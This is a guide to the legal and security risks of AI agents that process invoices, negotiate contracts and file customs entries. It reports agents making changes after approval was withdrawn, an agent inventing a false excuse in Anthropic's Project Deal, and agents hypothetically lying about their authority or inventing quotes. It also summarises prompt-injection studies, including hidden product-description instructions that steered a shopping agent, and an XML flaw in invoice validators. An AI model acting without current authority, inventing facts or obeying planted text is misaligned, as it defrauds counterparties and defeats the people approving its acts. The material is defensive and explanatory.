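How often such text works depends heavily on the model and on the attacker's effort. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) placed commands in documents that ten models had to read. With seven ready-made attack texts, GPT-5.5 never obeyed, Claude Haiku 4.5 could be made to obey in 17.9% of the test's 56 combinations of task and command, and Grok 4.3 could be made to obey in all of them. Haiku's figure rose to 98.2% when attackers could adapt their text to the model. A business therefore learns little about its agent's security from seeing a few well-known attack phrases fail.

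The same researchers found that models are less likely to obey instructions in a document when they receive it as an image. Converting the documents to images cut Haiku's rate from 98.2% to 10.7%. A business could do this with invoices, but it would have to make the image from the XML data, because the PDF layer of a hybrid invoice doesn't count for VAT.

How a person words the task also matters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much they left to outside documents. "Pay the bill in this file" names the action but leaves the payee and the amount to the file. "Do everything on this list" leaves the action open too. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of the open-ended cases, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of the two more specific kinds. That model is old, and the same attack hardly ever worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. But an accounts department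 that tells its agent to "deal with whatever is in the inbox" is still giving it the riskiest kind of instruction.

Filters that look for suspicious commands were less effective than they first seemed. One blocked the standard attack every time on GPT-4o-mini, but attacks that adapted to the defence got through in 28.0% of cases. Ma and colleagues point out that planted text can look like ordinary data instead of an instruction, as a false account number on an invoice does. In the earlier test on industrial documents, false values were also harder to resist than crude commands.

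Defences that restrict what the agent can do held up better. One of them allows an action to use a sensitive value only if that value can be traced to the user. For an invoice, the payment software would accept account numbers only from the supplier record. Even if the agent misread the invoice completely, it could not send money to an account outside that record.

### What a signed payment proves

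Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets rules for purchases by AI agents. It uses three digitally signed records called mandates, one each for what the user wants, the exact contents of the cart, and the permission to pay. The signatures let a merchant verify that the user approved the purchase and that nobody changed it afterwards.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. Without an attack, the agent ranked sensible products first. When a dishonest seller's product description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted the user's preferences, such as brand. In a separate test, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials.

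The attacks worked without breaking or forging any signature. AP2 protects a purchase after the agent has put it together, and the planted text had influenced the agent before then.

Ten trials with one shopping request and one older model are too few to estimate how often this would happen. The protocol also requires the user to approve the cart, and Debi and colleagues measured the ranking, not whether a real shopper would have signed. A shopper who asked for one brand has a fair chance of noticing another, but a finance officer is much less likely to notice a wrong German account number, which has 22 characters. If the agent took that number from a tampered invoice, the officer's signature would prove that the officer approved the payment, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

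### When the checking software is the weak point

Attackers can also use a structured invoice against the program that opens it. XML lets a file refer to content stored elsewhere, and a poorly secured program will fetch whatever the file points to. A malicious invoice can therefore give an attacker access to files on the recipient's computer.

secvuln.info, a page of material from a talk at a German security conference in 2025, lists 13 e-invoicing products with this flaw, many of them viewers and validators. Most of the reports date from 2025. Several makers fixed the problem within a day or two, but two products on the list still had no complete fix. The page puts part of the blame on the EU's official validation rules. The only freely available software that can run them, a program called Saxon, is vulnerable unless the developer changes its settings.

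A business should keep its validator up to date and run it on a machine that holds no other sensitive files. It should also stop its agent from uploading invoices to free validation websites it finds through a search, because several of the flawed products were websites of that kind.

### Checking an invoice step by step

Here is how the hotel's agent could check the supplier's file:

1. Save the file as it arrived, validate it in the isolated program and keep the report.
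2. Compare the XML with the PDF page, including the bank details. The agent would find 400 lamps in one and 250 in the other, and stop.
3. Match the invoice to the order and the delivery note. This would catch the extra 150 lamps even if both layers agreed on 400. For a service there may be no delivery note, so whoever received the service has to confirm it.
4. Check the tax rate against the product list, and check whether the seller or the buyer owes the tax.
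5. Look for duplicates.
6. Compare the account number with the supplier record.
7. Pass the invoice to someone who can approve it. A different person releases the payment, and the payment software takes the amount from the approval and the account from the supplier record.

Step 3 also helps German businesses meet their legal duty to be able to show that an invoice is genuine and unaltered. Unless they use certain signatures or data-exchange systems, they need a reliable trail from the invoice to the goods. The BMF accepts comparing the invoice with the order, contract, delivery note or payment record as one way to create that trail.

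Checking for repeated invoice numbers won't catch every duplicate. When structured invoices to the German government became compulsory, nervous suppliers also sent a paper or PDF copy. E-Rechnung Bund's *Hinweise zur Rechnungsstellung* (2025), federal guidance for suppliers, warns that the extra copy can lead to a double payment and even to VAT being paid twice. An agent may read the number as "R-1047" in one copy and "R 1047" in the other and treat them as two invoices. It's safer to compare each invoice with what remains to be billed on the order. If the order was for 250 lamps and one invoice has already billed them all, a second invoice won't match anything left on the order.

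Step 7 matters even if the agent does everything else well, because if one login can add a supplier, approve an invoice and release the payment, a single successful prompt injection can do all three. Spending limits reduce the damage, but they don't stop a thief who asks for an ordinary amount.

A business should also measure how many bad invoices the agent lets through. If 20 invoices in 1,000 have something wrong with them, an agent that approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. In one task from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build useful agents, the model builds an agent to screen supplier invoices. The score on 60 test invoices gives as much weight to the share of bad invoices caught as to overall accuracy. The rest of the score depends on whether the agent names the right fault and gives a reason that a reviewer could act on.

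The task also omits the decision rule and all examples of several kinds of fault, so the model has to ask the customer what should count as a problem. Real accounts departments often have unwritten rules too. For example, an employee may know that one supplier always rounds up the freight charge and that nobody minds.

### Correcting an invoice

To correct the book invoice, the wholesaler sends a new structured file that is marked as a correction and clearly refers to the original invoice. It shows a net amount of €10,000, VAT of €700 at 7%, and a total of €10,700. If the shop has already paid, the wholesaler also refunds €1,200, and it generally has to do so before it can recover the excess VAT from the tax office. An email with the right rate would not be enough, because where the law requires a structured invoice, the BMF requires the correction to be structured too.

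An invoice doesn't always need correcting when the amount due changes. If the shop takes an agreed 2% discount for paying early, or gets money off because some covers were scratched, the original invoice can stand and both sides adjust their VAT. But if the wholesaler delivered fewer books than the invoice lists, the description is wrong and the wholesaler has to issue a correction. An agent therefore needs to know why an amount changed before it decides what to send.

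The buyer's agent shouldn't correct the invoice file, even when the mistake is obvious. The BMF accepts a buyer's own correction if the seller adopts it, but only for paper, PDF and other unstructured invoices. *Einschränkung der Rechnungsberichtigung auf „sonstige Rechnungen“*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that this restriction raises basic legal and practical problems. For now, the agent should hold the payment and ask the seller for a corrected file.

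An agent that translates "credit note" into German word for word could choose the wrong document type. A German dictionary may give "Gutschrift", but in German VAT law a Gutschrift is an invoice that the buyer issues on the seller's behalf.

The shop's agent then has to link the correction to the original. If it treats them as separate purchases, the shop will pay both €11,900 and €10,700 for the same books.

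## Negotiating, accepting and signing a contract

An agent can check a doubtful invoice against the contract, but it has nothing similar to check the contract against. It can also bind the importer sooner than the agent's manager expects, because a few emails about quantity, price and delivery can make a contract even if both sides plan to sign a longer document later.

### Commitments before anyone signs

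The lamp agent might send any of these messages in a normal month. Their legal effects are only probable, because courts look at the whole exchange.

| What the agent writes or does | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "What would 2,000 lamps cost?" | None |
| "We'll take 2,000 at $12 if you can deliver by 1 March" | An offer, which the supplier can accept by replying "yes" |
| "Agreed, contract to follow", in reply to a complete quote | Probably an acceptance, and the later document only records the deal |
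| Clicks "Place order" on the supplier's website | Usually an offer |
| "Please start on the mould while we finish the paperwork" | May create a contract for the mould, or even for the whole order |
| "April is fine too", after both sides have signed | May move the delivery date |
| "We won't be needing the rest" | May be a refusal to perform, for which the supplier can claim damages |

The click is only an offer because a website open to everyone just invites people to make offers, unless the seller makes clear that it intends to be bound. This rule is in article 11 of the 2005 convention on electronic communications (United Nations, 2007). Until the supplier confirms the order, the agent shouldn't report the lamps as bought. It also shouldn't order them elsewhere, because the supplier may still accept.

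An informal message can change a signed contract. If the supplier asks to delay shipping until April and the agent answers "fine", the importer may have given up its claim for late delivery. Many contracts allow only signed, written changes, but an email with a company name at the bottom can count as both. A clause that names the people who may agree to changes is safer.

Notices can take effect without anyone reading them. Under the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a message normally counts as received once it enters the system the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no one knows it is there. If a supplier's notice of termination arrives in the agent's mailbox and the agent files it without telling anyone, the deadline for responding still runs.

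The agent also has to address notices correctly. Suppose a supply contract renews for a year, with a minimum purchase of 8,000 lamps ($96,000), unless the importer gives notice by 1 November. The contract names an address for notices, but the agent addresses the draft to the salesperson it usually deals with, and the manager sends it without checking. Under the UN convention, a message sent to an address other than the one named counts as received only when the recipient can retrieve it and knows that it is there. If the salesperson is on holiday until 3 November, the notice may be late, and the importer may have to buy another 8,000 lamps.

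English lawyers mark negotiating messages "subject to contract", which normally means that there is no deal until both sides have signed. American lawyers tend to say this in a full sentence. The importer can have its software add such a line to every negotiating message, so that including it doesn't depend on the model. The line has to stay off real orders, though, or the supplier could argue that the importer never ordered anything.

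The label "subject to contract" can lose its effect if both sides behave as though they have a deal. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), a dairy company was buying packaging machinery under a draft contract that was to have no effect until both sides signed it. They never signed, but the supplier went ahead with the work and the dairy company made substantial payments. The UK Supreme Court held that they had a contract and had waived the need for signatures. An agent negotiating "subject to contract" therefore shouldn't pay a deposit, accept a delivery or ask the supplier to start work.

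### Whose signature it is

Most orders don't need a signature, but an agent may sign more often than its user realises. Under UETA, an electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record or adopts "with the intent to sign". A name typed in an email or a click on "I agree" can be enough. In one official example, a person's computer orders goods when stock reaches a certain level and puts the person's name on the order, which counts as that person's signature. So when the lamp agent types the importer's name at the end of an order, the importer has signed it.

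Signing requires an intent to do something with legal effect, and a symbol doesn't prove that intent by itself. For example, a company may use a private key only to log in. According to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, American courts had disagreed about whether the letterhead on a fax was a signature. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), an English court held that a solicitor's automatic email footer was a signature on a contract for land. An importer should therefore decide which of its agent's actions count as signing, tell its suppliers which ones do, and give the agent a separate key for those actions.

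The agent should sign in the company's name, not the purchasing manager's. If a contract requires the manager's signature and the agent pastes in a saved image of it, the manager has not signed the contract. The supplier may still hold the company to the deal, even though the review that the signature was meant to guarantee never took place.

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, only a human being can be the signatory of an electronic signature. A company uses an electronic seal instead, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it. Software that applies the company's own key is therefore probably applying a seal, and national law decides whether the seal also expresses agreement to a contract.

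A court in the EU may not reject a signature just because it is electronic, but only a "qualified" signature automatically has the same effect as a handwritten one. For a qualified signature, an approved provider must check the signer's identity, and the signer must use a certified device and a key that they can keep under their sole control. A manager who gives the agent the key and the PIN gives up that control, so the signature no longer reliably shows that the manager signed.

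Some documents need more than a typed name. Where German law requires written form, an electronic document normally needs a qualified electronic signature, and a sale of land needs a notary. UETA allows notarised documents in electronic form, but the notary has to sign as well. The UN convention doesn't cover bills of lading or promissory notes, which entitle whoever holds them to goods or money. The lamp agent should pass all of these documents to a person.

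### *Quoine v B2C2*

If the agent agrees to something its principal never wanted, the principal will first think of pleading mistake. The leading judgment on that defence for contracts made by programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main trader, accounting for about 98% of the trades that kept the market liquid. It based its prices on those of other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update its trading software, so the software stopped placing new orders to trade the cryptocurrency ether against bitcoin. The existing orders ran down over the next six days.

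Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program was set to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at that rate, for 3,092 bitcoin.

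Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as "irreversible". B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it.

Nobody at either firm knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Because both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, the judges decided by four to one to look at the programmer's knowledge. They asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and had set out to profit from the mistake. The relevant period ran from when the program was written to when the trade was made. A firm that discovers a fault and lets its program exploit it therefore can't rely on its earlier innocence.

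Maxime Boonen, B2C2's director and programmer, had added the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm in unusual markets, and he had lowered it from 50 bitcoin to 10. He had not foreseen the chain of failures at Quoine. The majority also found that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, and at common law a wrong assumption about the circumstances isn't enough to void the contract. The mistake must be about a term of the contract, and theirs was not, because the software buying for them had bought at the best available price, as designed.

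The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought Mance's test artificial because both sides had chosen to trade without a final check of each deal.

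If the agent is a language model, a court could look at what the people who instructed and supervised it knew, instead of what the programmer knew, since the majority also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Those people will often know nothing about the order, which makes the defence very hard to prove. Mance's test would work for a language model unchanged.

In the lamp example, the importer made the mistake, so its case depends on what the supplier knew. If a salesperson sees the order, thinks "they've added a zero" and hurries to accept it, the importer has a good case. In an earlier Singapore case, *Digilandmall* (2005), buyers ordered S$3,854 printers that a website had mistakenly priced at S$66, and they lost because they had known about the error. If the supplier's software accepted the order, the importer would have to prove what the people who set it up or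 ran it knew.

The reason for the agent's order also matters. If the agent misread 2,000 as 20,000, the mistake is about a term of the contract. If it chose 20,000 because it overestimated demand, the mistake is about the market, and on the majority's reasoning the contract would stand at common law even if the supplier had noticed the mistake.

### Rules for typing errors

Section 10 of UETA and article 14 of the UN convention let a person undo an error made while dealing with the other side's automated system if the system gave no chance to correct it. This applies regardless of what the other side knew. The person must report the error quickly and must not have benefited from the goods. UETA cancels the effect of the whole record and requires the person to take reasonable steps to return whatever arrived, while the UN convention lets the person withdraw only the part that contains the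 error.

Section 10 is in force in West Virginia, for example, under the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. The convention has a narrower reach, since Iran was only the 21st state to join, according to UNCITRAL's *Iran ratifies the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2025).

| What happened | UETA, section 10 | UN convention, article 14 |
|---|---|---|
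| An employee types 20,000 into the supplier's ordering bot, which accepts at once | Probably relief | Relief |
| The same, but the bot first shows the total and asks for confirmation | No relief under this rule | No relief |
| The importer's agent misreads 2,000 and orders 20,000 | No relief under this rule, because no individual made the error | No relief, because no natural person made it |
| The importer's agent decides that 20,000 is the right number | No relief | No relief |
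| The supplier had agreed to phone the importer about any order above 5,000 and didn't | Probably relief, if the agent misread the number and the importer kept its side of the procedure | No rule on this |

(The first cell is only "probably" because UETA gives the right to "the individual", whereas the UN text also mentions the party for whom the person was acting.)

These rules cover a human slip but not an agent's bad judgement. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws calls an error by the software a "system error" and leaves it to the general law of mistake, with one exception. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can escape an error that the procedure would have caught. This exception covers machine errors as well as human ones, which is a good reason to agree to confirm large orders by phone. It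 probably doesn't cover an order that the agent meant to place, because the record then contains exactly what the agent put there.

When the importer's agent sells lamps, the rules work against the importer. Suppose a shop's employee mistakenly asks the agent for 200 lamps instead of 20. If the agent accepts immediately, the shop may be able to cancel. If the agent first replies "That's 200 lamps for $4,000. Shall I place the order?", the shop has had a chance to correct the number. Under UETA, the importer can't exclude this rule in its terms of sale.

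### Model terms for businesses

Since these rules don't cover the agent's own errors, two businesses that trade regularly may prefer to deal with them in a contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers wording for this. It is a working draft of 28 May 2026 from a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, and the Institute has not approved it. Businesses can put the terms in a framework contract, which governs all their later orders, or a platform can put them in its rules.

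The parties first decide which systems are "eligible". They can list them by name, set technical specifications, set functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. If they use a list, an AI vendor may suddenly replace its model, leaving the importer using a system that isn't on it. The draft gives three possible consequences: the system's actions fall outside the contract's terms, using it is a breach, or the user has to honour whatever it does and compensate the other side for any loss. Under the third, the user can also lose the right to object to unexpected outcomes. Functional requirements, such as "can reject orders above a set quantity", would still apply after a change of model.

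The parties then choose a definition of "unexpected outcome". The three definitions can give different answers for the same 20,000 lamps:

| An outcome is unexpected if ... | Is the order for 20,000 lamps unexpected? |
|---|---|
| it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Yes, if the contract has a cap of 5,000 per order. Probably not, if it only mentions "restocking desk lamps" |
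| the parties could not reasonably have expected it from this kind of system, used for these purposes | Probably, after three years of orders for 2,000. But the supplier can argue that language models are known to misread numbers |
| it deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Yes, if the importer had set a limit of 2,500, even if the supplier never saw it |

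The third definition is risky for a supplier because the evidence is in the importer's settings. The first is the easiest to apply because, if the contract states the cap, the supplier's software can reject an order that exceeds it before a dispute arises.

The last issue is attribution. In all four options, the user normally bears the legal effects of what its system does, but the options differ in how they treat unexpected outcomes. Suppose the agent sends the order for 20,000 lamps on a Monday, and the order counts as unexpected under the contract. The supplier starts on Wednesday and spends $8,000 each working day on parts that it can't use for anything else. The importer finds the order the following Monday, by which time the supplier has spent $24,000. As before, the importer loses $66,000 if it has to take all the lamps and resell the ones it doesn't need.

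| Option | The importer writes to the supplier as soon as it finds the order | The importer stays silent until the lamps arrive |
|---|---|---|
| A: no effect on the user, and no notice needed | The supplier loses $24,000 | The supplier is left with 20,000 lamps |
| B: the user may object promptly, and the two sides review the order together | The importer loses $66,000 unless the supplier agrees to release it | The importer loses $66,000 |
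| C: no effect on the user, who must promptly reject the order or may promptly accept it | The supplier loses $24,000, if the notice was prompt | Unclear, because the draft has no rule for missing notice |
| D: no effect on the user, but only with prompt notice | The supplier loses $24,000, if the notice was prompt | The importer loses $66,000 |

Option B gives the importer little more than a right to ask. Option C lets it keep the order if lamp prices have risen and drop it if they have fallen, although the need for prompt notice limits this. Under A, C and D, the importer is released from the whole order, so it has to reorder the 2,000 lamps it needed.

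None of the options defines "prompt", and the draft doesn't specify whether the time starts when the order is placed or when someone discovers it. If it starts with the order, a week may well be too long. The parties could write "by the end of the business day after the supplier confirms the order" and have the supplier send confirmations to a mailbox that a person reads. A weekly review of the agent's orders would then be too slow.

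Options A, C and D are also better for the user than the UN model law, under which the supplier loses the order only if it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect the order. Here a supplier that did nothing wrong can lose $24,000. The supplier could reasonably accept option D only if the importer pays the supplier's costs up to the time of the notice, which the draft doesn't provide for. The importer should probably agree to pay them, since $24,000 is much less than $66,000.

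### Agents on both sides

A right to reject a bad deal only helps people who notice that the deal is bad. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that people often won't notice. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, let AI agents trade their belongings for them. A Claude model first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without checking with anyone.

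Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees carried out the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that the agents made in one of the Opus runs.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is neutral. Of the 28 people who had each model once in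 the mixed runs, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's instructions affect how well their agents perform.

The participants were colleagues trading cheap items with their employer's money, and both models are now old. Nobody had a reason to cheat, and no deal went to court. An importer therefore can't assume a price gap of the same size on a $24,000 order. The finding that people didn't notice the gap is more worrying for a business, because a purchasing manager who sees only the final price has even less to compare it with. An importer could have two different models negotiate the same practice purchase and compare the results.

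One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. The seller had done nothing wrong and the agent hadn't mistyped anything, so neither the law of mistake nor the input-error rules would have undone a purchase like that.

### What the agent tells the other side

The agents in Project Deal also made things up. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person online. The false excuse did no harm, but in a business negotiation a false statement of fact that persuades the other side to sign can let that side cancel the contract or claim damages. Article 7 of the UN convention leaves any such rules in place.

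The lamp agent's mandate allows it to pay up to $12.50 per lamp, and it can offer $11.50 without revealing that limit. It can't claim that $11.50 is the most it is allowed to pay, or that another factory has quoted $11 when none has. If the supplier believes the invented quote and cuts its price from $12 to $11.20, it gives up $1,600 on 2,000 lamps and may have a claim against the importer. The agent needs a source for any fact it uses to persuade, just as it does for a field in a customs declaration.

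The agent should also be truthful about its authority. A human agent who claims authority that the principal never gave can be personally liable to the other side, but if an AI agent does this, the supplier will try to hold the importer responsible. If the supplier asks whether the agent can approve the $34,200 offer for 3,000 lamps, the agent should answer that the purchasing manager decides on orders of that size. If it has already told the supplier something false, it should alert the manager and correct the statement before anyone signs.

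## Submitting the document, keeping the record and correcting errors

Once the agent has a draft it can support, something still has to send it. An order, an invoice and an entry summary have different legal effects, but the commit step can follow the same procedure for all three:

1. Freeze the document. Save the exact file that will go out and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
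2. Show the approver the fields that carry legal effect, taken from the frozen file and not from the agent's summary of it.
3. Record the approval against the hash, so that it covers this version and no other.
4. Immediately before sending, check that the approval, the mandate and the facts behind them still hold.
5. Send the document once, under a unique submission number.
6. Get the receipt and compare the recipient's copy with the frozen file.

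These steps work best in a gateway, an ordinary program (not a language model) that holds the only login for sending documents, so the agent must hand the frozen file to it. A routine lamp order needs no approval beyond the mandate, and the gateway checks the order against it. For a customs entry, an officer or the broker must also certify the entry before the gateway sends it.

European payment law already ties an approval to the details of the payment. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires a payment provider to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to issue a code that works only for that amount and payee. For a batch of payments, adding, changing or deleting a single account number voids the code, according to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*. So if a finance officer approves payments to twelve suppliers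 and the agent adds a thirteenth, the officer has to approve the batch again.

The importer can tie an approval to the whole file or only to the fields with legal effect. Tying it to the whole file is safer because nobody can forget to list a field, but then even correcting a spelling mistake requires a new approval. That is a minor inconvenience for four customs entries a year and a bigger one for a hundred invoices a month.

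### Why an earlier approval may not be enough

An approval can fail to cover an act even if nothing changed between the two. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws, all since fixed, from three AI agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something other than what the user had approved, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed, for example when someone rewrote an approved script before it ran. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in one product, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

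The facts can also change while the document stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, and the business then blocks the vendor. The approval is now out of date, even though the invoice hasn't changed.

A time limit on approvals helps less than one might expect, because the effect of a delay varies widely between systems. *Approved Too Late* (2026) compared approval decisions before and after the same delay in five simulated systems, and between 5.3% and 48.4% of the decisions changed, depending on the system. It recommends pairing each approval with a rule for how long it stays valid and a fallback for when it lapses. For the lamp entry, the rule might be "valid until 5 p.m. today, unless the file, the supplier's documents or the tariff changes".

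Checking the conditions separately can also go wrong. Suppose the broker approves draft 1, the supplier corrects the quantity, and the broker approves draft 2 but then withdraws that approval. A program that checks for any live approval finds the one for draft 1. If it then checks only that it has the latest draft, draft 2 passes even though nobody currently approves it. Santos-Grueiro calls this "evidence pooling" and found it only in constructed cases, but it is easy to prevent. The gateway should look for one live approval that names the exact file being submitted.

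### What agents do when approval changes

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, which requires the system carrying out an act to confirm, in the same indivisible step, that one complete and current approval covers exactly that act.

Santos-Grueiro tested what happens without this check by giving five models 18 tasks in which they read a record, prepared a change and made it. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Some agents got no signal that this had happened, some got a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status.

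| Model | Unauthorized changes, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The "no signal" column is partly unfair to the models, because their ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. In those 14 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead eight times and Sonnet 5.5 nine times. The status tool helped only the model that used it consistently, GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12. When there was a notice, Qwen failed mostly because it sent the change along with the preparation, before the notice could arrive.

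When the service itself rechecked authority as it made the change, no unauthorized change got through. That follows from the design, because the check and the scoring used the same rule. The more informative result is that the service never refused a change in the runs where authority had stayed the same.

As in AuthorizationBench, the task scores did not reveal the unauthorized acts. On three customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the change anyway every time, and the benchmark gave them full marks.

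The tasks were artificial, each ran once per condition, and Fable has smaller totals because its provider refused many of the runs, so the exact rates won't apply to customs entries. But notices had a large effect on the stronger models, so an importer should notify the agent of a withdrawal as well as recheck at the gateway.

### A withdrawal on filing day

The lamp entry is due on Friday 22 January. At 10 a.m. the broker certifies version 1, with a customs value of $24,000 and duty of $1,920 under code B, and schedules it for submission at noon. At 11:20 the supplier confirms that the $1,500 of "other charges" was payment for a mould. The agent alerts the broker, who withdraws the certification at 11:25.

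If the filing software relies on the approval it read at 10 a.m., the entry goes out at noon despite the withdrawal, with $120 too little duty. A recheck at 11:15 would have found the approval still valid. A gateway that checks the approval at noon detects the withdrawal and blocks the entry. By then the agent has prepared version 2, with a value of $25,500 and duty of $2,040, and the broker certifies that version instead.

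The importer's gateway can't lock the customs computer while it checks, so a gap of a fraction of a second remains. If the gateway gets a single-use permission from a separate approval system, that permission may also remain valid after a withdrawal until it expires, so it should last for seconds, not hours.

A withdrawal of approval also has to reach whatever checks for approval. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a user approved a bank transfer, then typed a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. In all four such runs for each model, the software carried out the old transfer before it processed the message. Similarly, under *Revocation of power of attorney* in the Code of Federal Regulations, CBP must receive written notice for an importer to revoke a customs power of attorney, so an email to the broker is not enough.

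### How one order becomes two

Suppose the agent orders 1,500 lamps for $18,000 and the supplier's website times out. The order may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or the supplier may have accepted it but the reply was lost. The agent checks the supplier's list of orders, finds nothing and tries again. If the original order was just slow, the importer has now bought 3,000 lamps for $36,000, which is still within the $40,000 daily limit. A timeout can lead to a duplicate payment or declaration in the same way.

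*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking before a retry can't guarantee the lamps are bought exactly once. An order that never arrived looks the same to the agent as a very slow one until the slow one lands. To get the lamps if the order never arrived, the agent has to resend at some point. If the order is only slow and lands after that point, the agent will still resend and buy the lamps twice.

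Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked and found that it had already gone through. For the same models, duplicates occurred in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice. Waiting did not reliably prevent duplicates when delays varied widely. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

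The remedy is to attach a unique number to the request and have the recipient act on each number at most once. Adding this feature to every service cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the number from their first attempt or changed it when they retried, such as by adding "-retry1". The gateway should therefore assign the number when it freezes the document and reuse it for every attempt.

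*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead calculates the number from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a block of time. A retry just after the block ends would get a new number, and two separate orders for the same lamps within one block would share a number. Assigning one number to each approved document avoids both problems.

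The number only helps if the recipient checks it, so the importer should find out what its supplier, bank and filing software do with a repeated number. If a recipient doesn't check, the agent should ask a person to call instead of resending. Li found that agents made fewer duplicates when they couldn't look up the result (13%, against about 30% when they could), mainly because they asked for help. The software that connects the agent to the supplier shouldn't retry by itself either, because automatic retries cut the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%.

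Under the Massachusetts General Court's *When electronic record is sent and received*, the state's version of a UETA section, an automatic acknowledgement proves that a record arrived but not that its content matches what the sender sent. The gateway should therefore fetch the supplier's copy and compare it with the version it sent. If the copy differs or no receipt comes, the gateway marks the outcome "unknown" and holds whatever depends on it, such as a deposit. Zhang and colleagues' system follows a similar rule. It can also inspect changes within a business's own database before they become permanent, which no importer can do at customs.

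### The record to keep

If customs questions the lamp entry two years later, the importer needs to be able to reconstruct it from these items:

| What to keep | For the lamp entry |
|---|---|
| The mandate in force that day, and who signed it | The version that started on 4 January 2027, signed by a company officer |
| Source documents, as they arrived | Invoice, packing list, data sheet, the supplier's 11:20 email |
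| The history of each value | Customs value of $24,000 from the invoice, changed to $25,500 after the email |
| Questions and answers, word for word | The question about codes A and B, and the broker's reply |
| Approvals and withdrawals, with what the approver saw | Version 1 certified at 10:00 and withdrawn at 11:25; version 2 certified at 1:05 p.m. |
| Every frozen version and its hash | Both versions, including the one that never went out |
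| Submission number, each attempt, and the software and model versions | One attempt at 1:06 p.m. |
| The receipt and the comparison | Customs' response, matched to version 2 |

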